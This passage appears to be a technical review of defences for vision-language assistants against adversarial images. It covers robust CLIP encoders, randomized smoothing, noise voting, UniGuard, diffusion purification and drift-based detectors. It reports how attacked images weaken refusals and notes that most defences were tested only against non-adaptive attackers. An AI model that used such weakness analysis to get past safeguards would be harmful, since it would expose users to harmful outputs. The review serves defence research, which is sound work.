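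Developers also need a way to choose a point on the curve between clean and robust accuracy, and each new point normally requires another training run. *Tug-of-War No More* (Dong, Qu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by combining models that others have already trained. Subtracting a pretrained model's parameters from those of a fine-tuned version gives a "task vector", which records what fine-tuning changed. A developer can take one task vector from ordinary fine-tuning and another from adversarial fine-tuning, then add a share of each to the pretrained model.

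Simple addition trades clean accuracy for robustness at a nearly constant rate between the two models. Dong, Qu and colleagues attribute this to giving every parameter equal weight, even though some parameters help with both goals while others help with one and harm the other. Their method uses gradients to estimate how much each parameter affects the model's predictions on both goals. It keeps the changes that leave predictions stable and shrinks those that interfere with the other goal. They report better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than earlier methods. This reduces the trade-off, but a developer still has to choose a balance.

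### Assistants that read better than LLaVA

Almost all of these results come from LLaVA, which reads poorly to begin with. Liu, Gui and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, two open assistants from 2025 that don't use CLIP's encoder. Their TextVQA scores on clean images are:

| Assistant | Undefended | FARE | AdPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 37.1 | 31.9 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 79.3 | 65.1 | 79.2 |
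| InternVL3.5 | 78.2 | 62.4 | 79.0 |

FARE lowers the two newer assistants' reading scores by 14 and 16 points, about three times LLaVA's drop. The relative drops are closer, at 18% and 20% compared with 14% for LLaVA. The newer assistants' larger drops support the suspicion that tests on LLaVA understate the harm to reading. Captioning is again much less sensitive, and Qwen2.5-VL's COCO score falls by only 5%.

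AdPO doesn't seem to reduce the newer assistants' capability. Under attack, it scores 37.2 on TextVQA with Qwen2.5-VL and 36.4 with InternVL3.5, compared with 20.8 and 22.4 for FARE. If these results hold up, they are the strongest evidence that present methods cause most of the reading loss at small attack budgets. However, they come from an appendix that doesn't state the attack budget, and Malik and colleagues' stronger attack has been tried on AdPO only in LLaVA. With AdPO, an attacker can still cut the newer assistants' reading scores by more than half.

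TextVQA is also a fairly easy reading test. It asks about words in everyday photographs, such as brand names and street signs, which are often large and high in contrast. Malik and colleagues; Wang, Xie and colleagues; and Liu, Gui and colleagues all rely on it to measure reading, and none of them reports scores on scanned documents or charts. People use the newer assistants to read documents and charts, where the answer may depend on a thin line or a decimal point.

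## How does robust training change what an encoder sees?

Adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP blur its input and barely react to it in the first attention step. These two changes provide most of the protection, while changes to deeper layers mainly make the encoder worse on unfamiliar kinds of image. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *What Makes VLMs Robust?* by analyzing FARE and TeCoA, two of the robust encoders that other teams tested in LLaVA.

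### Replacing CLIP piece by piece

CLIP's image encoder starts with an embedding layer, which turns each patch of the image into a vector by taking weighted sums of its pixel values. A stack of blocks then refines the vectors. Each block has an attention step, which mixes information from the other patches into each patch's vector, and a small network that processes each vector separately. Both add their output to the existing vectors instead of replacing them.

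Nie and colleagues started with undefended CLIP and replaced its parts with FARE's, working from the first layer towards the last. After each replacement, they attacked the hybrid with a budget of 4/255 and measured its accuracy on the object photographs in Caltech256. Undefended CLIP scored 0%. Replacing only the embedding layer raised accuracy to 55.0%, and also replacing the attention step of the first block raised it to 80.7%. CLIP's clean accuracy on the dataset is about 88%, so replacing the remaining layers could raise it only a little further. The pattern was the same on four other sets of object photographs, and with TeCoA's parts instead of FARE's.

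These percentages are probably too high, because the attack seems to have been weak. Nie and colleagues report that an attack at 4/255 lowers FARE's average accuracy on 16 datasets from 56.2% to 52.8%. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), the paper that introduced FARE, a more thorough attack, also at 4/255, lowered FARE's average on 13 datasets from 61.1% to 32.4%. The datasets differ, but not enough to explain such a large gap. But every hybrid faced the same attack, so the finding that the early layers matter most may still hold.

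A second comparison also suggests that robust training changes the early layers. Nie and colleagues measured how similarly layers of the robust encoders and ordinary CLIP arrange the same images. The first block of each robust encoder resembled no layer of ordinary CLIP, while CLIP's first block resembled roughly the third to sixth blocks of the robust encoders. Fine-tuning seems to delay the detection of edges and textures by a few blocks.

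### A blur and a fixed response

Robust training changes how strongly the embedding layer responds to different spatial frequencies. Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern of light and dark repeats across an image. Broad shapes have low spatial frequencies, and fine textures and thin strokes have high ones. Nie and colleagues compared the weights of the two embedding layers and found that FARE's responded more strongly than CLIP's to low frequencies and about equally or less strongly to high ones, which in effect blurs the image.

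The first attention step of the robust encoder FARE produces nearly the same output for every image. Nie and colleagues compared the step's output for a plain white image with its outputs for 500 random images, using a similarity score that equals 1 when two outputs point in the same direction. The average score was 0.95 for FARE and 0.37 for CLIP. FARE's first attention step therefore contributes almost no information about the image, though information about the image still reaches the next block because the step's output is added to the existing vectors.

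The robust encoder's attention concentrates on bright, empty areas such as a white background, while CLIP's follows the outlines of objects. Nie and colleagues suggest that small changes to white areas have little effect. By their estimate, the parts of the attention step that concentrate on white areas contribute most to robustness. This supports the link between the fixed response and robustness, but it doesn't show why white areas in particular should help.

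### Why a blur helps, and why it isn't enough

An earlier paper by the same group, *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), measured which frequencies are most useful to an attacker. In four versions of CLIP, 89% to 95% of the gradient energy, a measure of how strongly small changes affect the loss, lay in the middle and high frequencies. An attack restricted to low frequencies needed a perturbation limit of 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack with a limit of 2/255, and it left visible waves in the picture.

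Removing fine patterns is still not a complete defence. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that an ordinary classifier is vulnerable at almost every frequency, so an attacker who can't use high frequencies can use others. The study also found that adversarial training moves the most damaging changes towards low frequencies. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) summarises earlier work as showing that ordinary classifiers are sensitive to noise at all but the low frequencies, while adversarially trained ones are instead sensitive to noise at low frequencies.

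A robustly trained encoder also uses less of the image. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) split images into coarse and fine components and found that adversarially trained classifiers depend heavily on the coarse components and overlook the fine ones. For CLIP, *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning reduces the encoder's response to pixel changes by orders of magnitude, and argues that this makes the encoder "less expressive". FARE retains more of this sensitivity than TeCoA, which is consistent with FARE's better scores on ordinary images.

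### Why deeper changes hurt unfamiliar images

On ImageNet, which FARE was trained on, the replacement experiment showed the familiar trade-off. Swapping in FARE's early layers raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. On Flowers102, a dataset of flower species, both scores fell as the replacement moved into the deeper layers. The same happened on datasets of food dishes and car models, with both FARE's and TeCoA's layers.

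Nie and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, the same explanation Wang, Xie and colleagues gave when fine-tuned encoders lost accuracy on cars and satellite images. The middle and deep layers combine edges and textures into recognisable objects, and fine-tuning on ImageNet specialises them in the objects it contains. A mismatch between the two networks cannot explain the decline, because the hybrid is entirely FARE after the last replacement, and it does worse on these datasets than hybrids that keep CLIP's deeper layers.

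So some of a robust encoder's loss brings no protection, at least outside ImageNet, which agrees with what Malik and colleagues found for AdvXL.

Training on images with ordinary damage, rather than adversarial changes, has a different effect. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image classifier on 10,000 photographs that they had blurred or covered with random noise. Accuracy on blurred images rose from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%, and accuracy on untouched images barely changed. The improvement appeared in the middle and late blocks, and the features the network detects stayed almost the same. But training on one kind of damage did not help with the other. Adversarial training has to cover the worst change within the budget, which may be why it alters the first layers so much. The much smaller amount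 of training in this study could also explain part of the difference.

### Copying only the useful changes

R-Adapt, the defence that Nie and colleagues built on their analysis, leaves all of CLIP's weights as they were. It blurs the image before the embedding layer and then mixes a fixed response into the first attention step:

new output = α·A + β·h

Here h is the step's normal output, A is a fixed set of vectors called the anchor, and α and β are constants. The simplest version takes A from CLIP's response to a white image and needs no training. Another takes A from FARE's response to a white image and sets β to 0, which discards h. The R-Adapt+ version starts with CLIP's response and adjusts A on 2,000 attacked ImageNet photographs, whereas FARE was trained on 1.28 million photographs.

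The blur has an exact formula, so its effect on fine detail is easy to calculate. If a pattern repeats D times across the image and the cut-off is D₀, then

share of contrast kept = exp(−D² / (2·D₀²))

R-Adapt normally uses a cut-off of 40. In an image 224 pixels wide, strokes that repeat every 4 pixels repeat 56 times, so they keep about 38% of their contrast (exp(−56²/3,200)). Strokes that repeat every 16 pixels repeat 14 times and keep about 94%.

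| Pattern repeats every | Repeats across 224 pixels | Kept, cut-off 10 | Kept, cut-off 40 | Kept, cut-off 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 112 | 0% | 2% | 18% |
| 4 pixels | 56 | 0% | 38% | 65% |
| 8 pixels | 28 | 2% | 78% | 90% |
| 16 pixels | 14 | 38% | 94% | 97% |

Nie and colleagues tried other cut-offs. At 10, clean accuracy dropped to about 70%, and at 60 enough of the attack got through to lower robust accuracy to 68%.

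The filter weakens fine strokes without deleting them. Black print on white paper keeps 38% of its contrast, or about 96 brightness steps, which is far more than an attacker can add. Grey print with a contrast of 20 steps would keep 7.5. The filter shrinks an attacker's changes in the same proportion, so a change of 4 steps in a 4-pixel pattern is still 1.5 steps after the blur. Undefended CLIP averages only 1.6% accuracy against an attack of a single brightness step, so an attacker who allows for the filter should be able to do serious damage if the blur is the only defence.

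The formula counts repeats across the whole image, so extra pixels don't help if the cut-off stays at 40. Most letters have about two upright strokes, so a ten-letter word that fills the image's width has about 20, and they keep 88% of their contrast. The strokes in a 40-letter line of the same width keep 14%, and those in an 80-letter line keep almost none. A developer could avoid this by raising the cut-off in proportion to the image's width in pixels.

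### An average that hides uneven losses

Nie and colleagues tested R-Adapt as an image classifier on 16 datasets. The table gives average accuracies (in %), with an attack budget of 4/255. APGD is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, and PGD is the basic step-by-step search.

| Encoder | Clean | Robust, APGD | Robust, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, undefended | 69.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 49.6 | 48.2 | 48.4 |
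| FARE | 56.2 | 52.8 | 53.7 |
| R-Adapt, anchor from CLIP | 66.2 | 48.4 | 39.2 |
| R-Adapt, anchor from FARE | 64.5 | 55.6 | 53.8 |
| R-Adapt+ | 67.0 | 57.2 | 53.5 |

R-Adapt+ loses 2.8 points of clean accuracy, while FARE loses 13.6. The version that discards the first attention step's normal output still scores 64.5%, so CLIP can classify most images almost as well without that output.

The gain in robustness is less certain. Nie and colleagues present the 57.2% as an AutoAttack result, but plain PGD lowers R-Adapt+'s score further, which suggests that APGD worked poorly against it. Using the lower of the two scores for each encoder, R-Adapt+ has 53.5% and FARE 52.8%, a lead of less than 1 point instead of 4.4. A stronger attack might lower both scores a great deal, as it did for FARE in *Robust CLIP*.

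The average clean loss of 2.8 points also conceals large differences between tasks. Nie and colleagues tested the blur and the anchor separately on four datasets:

| Dataset | CLIP, clean | Blur only, clean | Anchor only, clean | Both, clean | Both, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 (objects) | 88.1 | 87.3 | 88.3 | 86.9 | 82.5 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 66.8 | 64.9 | 67.2 | 65.9 | 58.2 |
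| Food101 (dishes) | 90.8 | 85.8 | 84.1 | 80.6 | 71.3 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 54.8 | 52.0 | 42.2 | 46.2 | 36.7 |

With both parts in place, accuracy falls by less than 1 point on scenes but by 10.2 points on dishes. The layout of a picture is often enough to tell a beach from a kitchen, whereas two noodle soups may differ only in texture. Some datasets in the average can hardly show a loss. On PCAM, where the task is to tell whether a tissue sample contains cancer, R-Adapt+ scores 52.4%, little better than chance.

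The blur explains only part of the drop in performance. On satellite images, the blur alone lowers performance by 2.8 points, while the anchor alone lowers it by 12.6. Edges and textures that CLIP picks up in the first attention step seem to matter for these images, and the fixed response suppresses them.

An ordinary low-pass filter, which also removes fine patterns, has similarly uneven effects in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*. It lowered one CLIP encoder's clean accuracy from 97.5% to 96.9% on STL10, which has ten broad classes, but from 65.2% to 54.0% on identifying car models. The average loss across pets, flowers, dishes and cars was 9.8 points for the encoder with the largest patches and 5.4 points for the largest encoder, which also has the smallest patches. Better encoders can apparently recognize more in a blurred image.

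### Closer to human vision in some ways

Losing fine detail can make an encoder better match people's judgements of how similar two images are. A perceptual metric estimates how alike two images look to a person, and *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) found that robust CLIP encoders make better perceptual metrics than ordinary CLIP does. An ordinary encoder may give very different vectors to two images that look identical to a person, which makes it a poor measure of visual similarity.

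*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* compared networks with recordings from the primary visual cortex of monkeys, an early stage of visual processing. The spatial frequencies that robust networks responded to best were closer to those of the monkeys' neurons, while ordinary networks favoured finer patterns. Networks trained to resemble brain activity also tend to become more robust, and Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) propose in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* that a preference for low frequencies is part of the reason.

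Adversarial training makes networks less like people in one respect, the range of spatial frequencies they use to recognise objects. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) added noise at one spatial frequency at a time to photographs and measured how well 14 people and 76 networks could still recognise the objects. People relied on a narrow band of frequencies, the highest about twice the lowest. The networks' band was two to four times as wide, and adversarial training widened it further. Robust networks may come to depend on coarse patterns while still using some of the finer ones, which would reconcile this result with the other findings.

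Matching human judgements of similarity, even perfectly, would be the wrong goal for a task such as reading invoices, because a good perceptual metric should rate two pages that differ by one decimal point as nearly the same.

### Does the blur explain the loss in reading?

A blur would explain FARE's large loss on TextVQA, since letters consist of thin strokes. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) gives this explanation some indirect support. It filtered out only the finest variation between neighbouring image vectors inside the language model, and performance fell most on reading text and charts, and less on general questions about pictures. However, the filter acted on the grid of vectors, where the finest pattern spans two patches, so the result does not show how much pixel-level blur an encoder can tolerate.

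A blur can also make text easier for assistants to read. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026) tested them on words that a fine texture obscures. Blurring the images raised the reading score from 26.4 to 39.3 out of 100. With only 64 image vectors, a stronger blur raised it from 29.2 to 67.0. Changing only the contrast helped much less.

*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) introduces 300 images that each contain two texts, one in sharp outlines and one in soft shading. People could read both. At 512 by 512 pixels, most of the six commercial models tested read the outlined text nearly as well as people did, but they almost never read all of the shaded text. When the images were reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the models could read the shaded text but not the outlined text. An encoder that favours coarse patterns might therefore read large, soft lettering better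 than ordinary CLIP does, but small print worse.

This evidence doesn't establish that the blur causes FARE's reading loss. Nie and colleagues' layer analysis measures classification, and they tested assistants on objects in photographs. The fixed attention response or the specialised deeper layers could be responsible instead. Results on satellite images show that the attention response can do more harm than the blur.

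Replacing layers inside an assistant would help separate these causes. If LLaVA read small print well with only FARE's embedding layer and first attention step swapped in, most of the reading loss would come from the deeper layers and would be avoidable. If it still read badly, the loss would come from the same layers that provide most of the protection and would be much harder to remove.

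## How do defences that alter the image work, and how much do they protect?

A developer can alter each image before the encoder processes it, instead of hardening the encoder itself. This takes little or no retraining, and some versions work on assistants whose parameters are secret. In published tests, several defences of this kind cut the success rate of attacks by about half or more, but most of the attackers computed their images without accounting for the defence.

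### Random noise

Adding random noise to an attacked image often stops the attack from working, even though the attacker's pattern is still there. The attacker tuned that pattern to one exact set of pixel values, and the noise changes those values.

The noise has to be strong. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, measured how far CLIP's vector for an image moves when they add noise to the pixels:

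drift = ‖g(x) − g(x + noise)‖

With weak random noise, the encoder's vectors for attacked images drifted slightly less than those for ordinary images, but with strong noise they drifted much more. The proposed explanation is that an attack pushes the vector into a small pocket of wrong answers. Weak noise leaves it there, while strong noise moves it out, close to where a noisy copy of the untouched image would be. Against attacks with a budget of 4/255, random changes of up to 4/255 gave CLIP no useful protection, but changes of up to 48/255 restored much of its accuracy. The difference in drift largely disappeared in adversarially trained CLIP encoders.

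The same thing happens in a complete assistant. When Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 with ordinary CLIP, adding noise raised its scores under their stronger attack from near zero to about the level of assistants with robust encoders. Noise also brought the vectors reaching the language model closer to those from the untouched image, raising their similarity from 0.53 to 0.71 (the maximum is 1). This undoes only part of the damage, since the similarity in their adversarially trained assistant was about 0.95 with or without noise.

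The protection survived an attacker who knew about the noise and averaged over many noisy copies when computing the change to the image. It did not extend to fully adaptive attackers, who design the whole attack around the defence. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend noise only where the attacker does not know how the image is processed after it arrives.

### A guarantee from many noisy copies

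Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common answer. This makes it possible to prove robustness instead of only testing for it. The standard version comes from a 2019 paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends it to assistants.

Let the noise z contain one random number for each pixel value, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Suppose the model gives answer A for a share p of all noisy copies x + z, where p is more than one half. An attacker then adds a change of length r, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Length therefore grows with both the number of pixel values changed and the size of each change.

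The attack moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r in one direction. The further a copy lies behind the centre of the cloud, the rarer it becomes. In the worst case for the defender, therefore, every copy behind a flat boundary gets answer A and every copy beyond it gets some other answer.

Positions along the attacker's direction follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The boundary has a share p of the cloud behind it, which puts it σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of the centre. (Φ(u) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below u, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.) The attack moves the centre r closer to the boundary, which leaves

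share with answer A after the attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

This stays above one half as long as r is smaller than

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The proof uses nothing about the model except p, so it covers every attacker, including one who knows the defence completely.

The radius is very small, though. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.1 and 90% agreement, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.13. An attacker who changes every value of a 336-pixel colour image by 8/255 makes a change of length

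(8/255) × √338,688 ≈ 18

which is about 140 times the radius. The guarantee covers an attacker who changes 16 of the 338,688 values by 8 steps each, but not one who changes 17.

Covering the whole budget at 90% agreement would take noise with σ ≈ 14, which is 14 times the difference between black and white. Even the average brightness of a 48-pixel square would then be off by about 17% of the full range. A photograph would keep only its largest blotches, and a page of text would disappear. The model could no longer give the same answer 90% of the time to any question about detail.

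This limits what smoothing can prove, but other defences may still do better. The radius is a minimum, and a smoothed model can resist changes to the image much larger than that if it does not match the worst case in the proof.

The guarantee also covers changes that the attacker cannot make. A change of length 18 could turn 111 pixels from black to white, which is enough to rewrite a price on an invoice. A system that ignored every change of that length would have to misread some untouched invoices. An attacker limited to 8 steps per value can't rewrite the price, so resisting that attacker doesn't require ignoring every change of that length.

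For a page in pure black and white, Nakkiran's rounding step already gives complete protection against the 8/255 budget.

### From votes to sentences

Smoothing counts identical answers, but an assistant can phrase the same answer in many ways. Seferis and colleagues therefore add a second language model, which takes the replies one at a time and puts each in a group with the same meaning, or in a new group if none matches. The final answer comes from the largest group. In simpler versions, the second model only labels replies as harmful or harmless, or matches them to a fixed list of robot commands.

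The judge can make mistakes. If there are two possible answers and the judge mistakes each for the other with probability e, the share of votes q that A appears to get is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, and the true share is

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

If the apparent share q is 0.9 and the error rate e is 0.05, the true share p is 0.94. The true share is higher because random mistakes make a majority look smaller. Seferis and colleagues use this to prove that q is a safe estimate of p whenever e is below one half, even if e is unknown.

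However, the proof assumes that the judge's mistakes are equally likely in both directions, which may not be true of real judges. Suppose 45% of the replies are harmless, and the judge mistakes a fifth of the harmful ones for harmless but never the reverse. Harmless replies then appear to be a 56% majority, and the certificate is false.

Smoothing also takes many copies, because the defender has to estimate p from a sample and allow for the chance that the sample is unlucky. At the 99.9% confidence level that Seferis and colleagues use, n copies give about 1 − 5.4/√n of the ideal radius, or 46% for 100 copies and 95% for 10,000. Their tests on LLaVA-1.6 roughly match this formula. A hundred copies took 2.8 seconds on four data-centre processors, and a thousand took 38 seconds. The tests used requests for harmful material and strong noise (σ = 0.5). Smoothing stabilises the majority answer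 even when that answer is bad, and one request got no certificate because most of the assistant's replies to the noisy copies were harmful.

Even with this noise and 10,000 unanimous replies, the certified radius would be only about 1.6. Changing every value of a 336-by-336-pixel image by one brightness step (1/255) produces a change of length 2.3, and this length grows with image size. The protection that noise gives against attacks at 8/255 has therefore been tested but not proven. The certificate also covers only the image, and smoothing the text of a prompt is a separate problem.

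### A vote among ten answers

*SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives up the guarantee and uses far fewer copies. The assistant answers the question ten times, once for the original image and once for each of nine noisy copies with σ = 0.1. A small language model turns the answers into vectors, and a clustering program splits them into two groups. The defence returns the answer nearest the centre of the larger group. If the noise breaks the attack in most of the copies, the corrupted answers end up in the minority. Ten answers are too few for a useful certificate, because even if all nine noisy copies produced the same answer, that would show with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.46.

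For each assistant, Su and colleagues computed one image that weakens its refusals, then paired it with harmful requests from seven categories. The vote cut the share of successful attacks on LLaVA-1.5 from 41.4% to 23.5%, and on the newer Qwen2.5-VL from 3.5% to 1.8%. We can learn little from the Qwen figures, because the attack rarely worked on that model even without the vote. On LLaVA, the benefit varied widely by category. The success rate fell from 51% to 17% for requests about fraud, but only from 54% to 46% for sexual content.

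Su and colleagues also varied the noise on a subset of the requests. Attack success fell from 58.8% with no defence to 30.9% at σ = 0.1 and 25.8% at σ = 0.3, and more noise did not lower it further. The assistant may comply with some of the remaining requests whatever the image, and altering the image cannot prevent that. The main comparison has no result for a single noisy copy, so it is unclear how much protection the vote adds beyond the noise alone. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) uses a similar vote over rephrased questions and leaves the image unchanged.

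### Blur, compression and designed noise

Unlike adding noise, blurring removes part of the attack, because it weakens fine patterns, including the picture's own. JPEG-style lossy compression has a similar effect, because it describes an image as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the faintest and finest ones to zero.

UniGuard adds a pattern that its developers designed for protection. Oh, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *UNIGUARD*, collected 574 harmful sentences c₁, c₂, … and one attacked image x′. They then searched for the pattern v that makes the assistant least likely to produce those sentences:

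minimise over v the sum of log P(cᵢ | x′ + v), subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε

The defence finds v with the same small-step search that an attack uses, but with the goal of making the reply safer. It then adds the same v to every image it receives. It also adds text to the user's prompt, either a string found by a similar search or a plain instruction to avoid harmful content.

Oh and colleagues compared UniGuard with simpler defences on LLaVA-1.5. They paired attacked images with prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and counted an attack as successful if a classifier rated the reply as toxic, profane, threatening, sexually explicit or an attack on someone's identity. The table gives the attack success rate in %, first with no limit on pixel changes and then with a limit of 64/255.

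| Defence | No limit | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 73.7 |
| Blur, 3 by 3 pixels | 39.0 | 31.5 |
| Heavy compression | 37.7 | 34.1 |
| Diffusion purification | 40.4 | 30.3 |
| UniGuard, pattern only, ε = 32/255 | 53.7 | not listed |
| UniGuard, pattern only, ε = 64/255 | 38.8 | not listed |
| UniGuard, optimised text only | 56.2 | not listed |
| UniGuard, pattern and optimised text | 25.2 | 20.0 |

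Reducing the attack success rate from 82% to 25% requires both the pattern and the text. The pattern alone leaves 38.8% of attacks successful, about the same as a simple blur, which needs no search. The comparison doesn't include blur with the added text, which might work just as well. Combining the pattern with the plain instruction lowers the rate to 25.7%, so optimising the text adds little.

The pattern also has to be strong. At 64/255, it can change each pixel value by up to eight times as much as an attacker with the common 8/255 budget. Because Oh and colleagues add the same pattern to every image, an attacker who learns it can account for it when computing the attack.

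### Regenerating the image

Diffusion purification uses an image generator as a repair tool. It first mixes the attacked image x′ with random noise:

xₜ = √a · x′ + √(1 − a) · noise

The number a starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the number of steps, t, grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise over the same number of steps, filling in what a natural picture would probably contain. Using more steps removes more of the attack but also more of the original picture.

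With few steps, purification does not fully clean the image. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, subtracted the untouched image from the purified one. After 50 to 150 steps, the remaining differences nearly followed a bell curve, which an attacker's changes do not, so purification had in effect turned the attack into random noise.

Their results for the assistant MiniGPT-4 support this. Between 54% and 67% of its replies were toxic at attack budgets of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255. Fifty steps of purification reduced the share to about 45% at every budget, compared with 44% for an ordinary image with random noise.

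That is still worse than the 35% for an ordinary image without noise, which suggests a danger in every defence that adds noise. The noise can weaken an assistant's refusals as well as the attack. Random noise with σ = 0.1 raised the share of toxic replies in all three assistants that Wang, Zuo and colleagues tested, for example from 50.5% to 57.2% in InternVL2. They suggest that this happened because developers had not trained the assistants on noisy images. In the SmoothGuard tests, noise evidently helped more than it harmed.

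DiffPure-VLM combines purification with a model that tolerates noise. Wang, Zuo and colleagues fine-tuned each assistant's encoder on about 6,500 examples, 2,000 of them about safety, and added random noise to most of the images. This took about three hours on one processor. The table gives the share of toxic replies (%) after this fine-tuning, for an attack with a budget of 32/255 and 50 steps of purification.

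| Assistant | Ordinary image | Attacked image | Attacked, then purified |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 29.9 | 70.6 | 33.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 43.6 | 62.5 | 43.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 16.0 | 53.7 | 13.6 |

The prompts provoke toxic replies on their own, so the first column shows roughly the best result that altering an attacked image can achieve. Purification removed about 91% of the attack's effect on InternVL2, 98% on LLaVA and all of it on MiniGPT-4. The middle column shows that the fine-tuning alone did not stop the attack. The success rates for UniGuard must also include some replies that the prompt would have provoked with any image.

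These attacks follow a standard procedure that does not account for the diffusion model. An adaptive attacker could include the model in the calculation. This would make the attack slower to compute, but nothing in the method rules it out.

### Altering only suspicious images

Altering every image also lowers accuracy on images that were never attacked, so several recent methods first try to detect an attack. The defence in *Beyond False Stability* adds strong noise to an image once and measures how far CLIP's vector for it moves. If this drift is large, the defence applies a protective step. Otherwise, CLIP classifies the original image.

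Malik, Naseer and Khan added this check to four existing defences. One adds strong noise to every image. Another, the counterattack from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, changes the pixels to push the image's vector away from its current position. A third averages the vectors of many noisy copies of the image and moves the image's vector towards that average. The fourth adjusts the text prompt for each image. The table gives the mean of clean and robust accuracy (%) on eight datasets that require fine distinctions, with an attack budget of 4/255.

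| Defence | Without the drift check | With the drift check |
|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | 63.0 | 66.6 |
| Counterattack | 65.7 | 71.4 |
| Moving towards a noisy average | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Adjusting the prompt | 68.8 | 73.2 |

On ImageNet and four variants of it, the check raised the counterattack's mean from 56.1% to 66.2%. The mean alone doesn't show whether a gain comes from attacked or untouched images. For strong noise, the check can only switch the defence off, which doesn't help attacked images, so the 3.6-point gain in the mean must come from untouched images, whose accuracy must have risen by at least 7 points.

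Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, build the detector into CLIP itself. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network respond in a particular way to a secret trigger, and normally an attacker plants it. Here the defender plants one that the attack itself triggers. From 1,000 attacked photographs, the researchers computed the average shift that attacks cause inside one layer, and kept only the part that lies in directions ordinary images hardly use. Call this shift t. They then edited the layer's weights W so that t produces an easily recognised output y:

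W′ = W + y·tᵀ / ‖t‖²

The edit needs no training. When the response along y passes a threshold, the defence changes the pixels by up to 4/255, first to move the vector away from its current position and then to move it towards the region where ordinary images lie. Across 16 datasets, this raised average accuracy from 1.0% to 52.3% under attacks that could change pixels by only 1/255. The defence ran up to 5.7 times as fast as leading methods with similar accuracy.

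In published results, such methods look stronger than robust encoders. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) lists results for a small CLIP encoder on nine datasets, also at 1/255. Robust accuracy averages 17.8% for FARE, 38.7% for the counterattack and 46.2% for COLA, a method that moves the image's vector towards those of the class captions. Fu and Zhang conclude that defences without training have more potential.

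That comparison may be unfair to FARE. Researchers normally attack a robust encoder directly, so the attacker already takes the defence into account. In both *Beyond False Stability* and *Backdoor as Probe*, the attack formula includes only CLIP, not the detector or the repair step. If the figures Fu and Zhang list were produced the same way, FARE was tested against a better-informed attacker than the other defences were.

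An attacker who knows about a detector has to fool CLIP and avoid detection at the same time. This is harder, but neither paper proves that it is impossible. Since noise failed to protect LLaVA against fully adaptive attackers, these newer methods would probably lose accuracy against such attackers too.

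## Do altered images harm reading, counting and small-object recognition?

Altered images can harm these tasks, but the measured harm varies widely. In one comparison, a light blur lowered an assistant's score on general questions about photographs by 2 points, while diffusion purification halved it. Random noise inevitably destroys some small, faint details, whichever model reads the image. Blur and shrinking seem to make larger print harder to read than noise does. Much of this evidence comes from studies of damaged images rather than defences, so it applies to defences only indirectly.

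### What noise must destroy

Suppose an invoice has a faint mark at a known spot with probability 1/2. The mark changes k pixel values by a contrast c each, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A defence then adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.

The best way to tell the versions apart is to add up the k values. The two possible totals differ by c·k, while the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only σ√k, because random errors partly cancel. A reader who sets a threshold halfway between the totals goes wrong only when the noise carries the total more than half the distance. This gives

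best possible accuracy = Φ(c√k / 2σ)

where Φ is the bell-curve function from randomised smoothing. The limit holds for any model that sees one noisy copy, however large the model and however good its training. Cutting off values beyond black or white can only lower it. The table gives the limit for σ = 0.1, the noise level in SmoothGuard.

| Contrast of the mark | 1 value | 4 values | 16 values | 64 values |
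|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (13 brightness steps) | 60% | 69% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.1 (26 steps) | 69% | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 (51 steps) | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 (128 steps) | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Noise destroys marks that are both faint and small. Black print on white paper survives easily because its contrast is near 1. Each pixel of a colour image counts as three values, because a grey mark changes the pixel's red, green and blue together.

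An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can already hide the marks in the first row, whatever their size. But noise also damages some marks the attacker cannot hide, such as a single value with a contrast of 51 steps.

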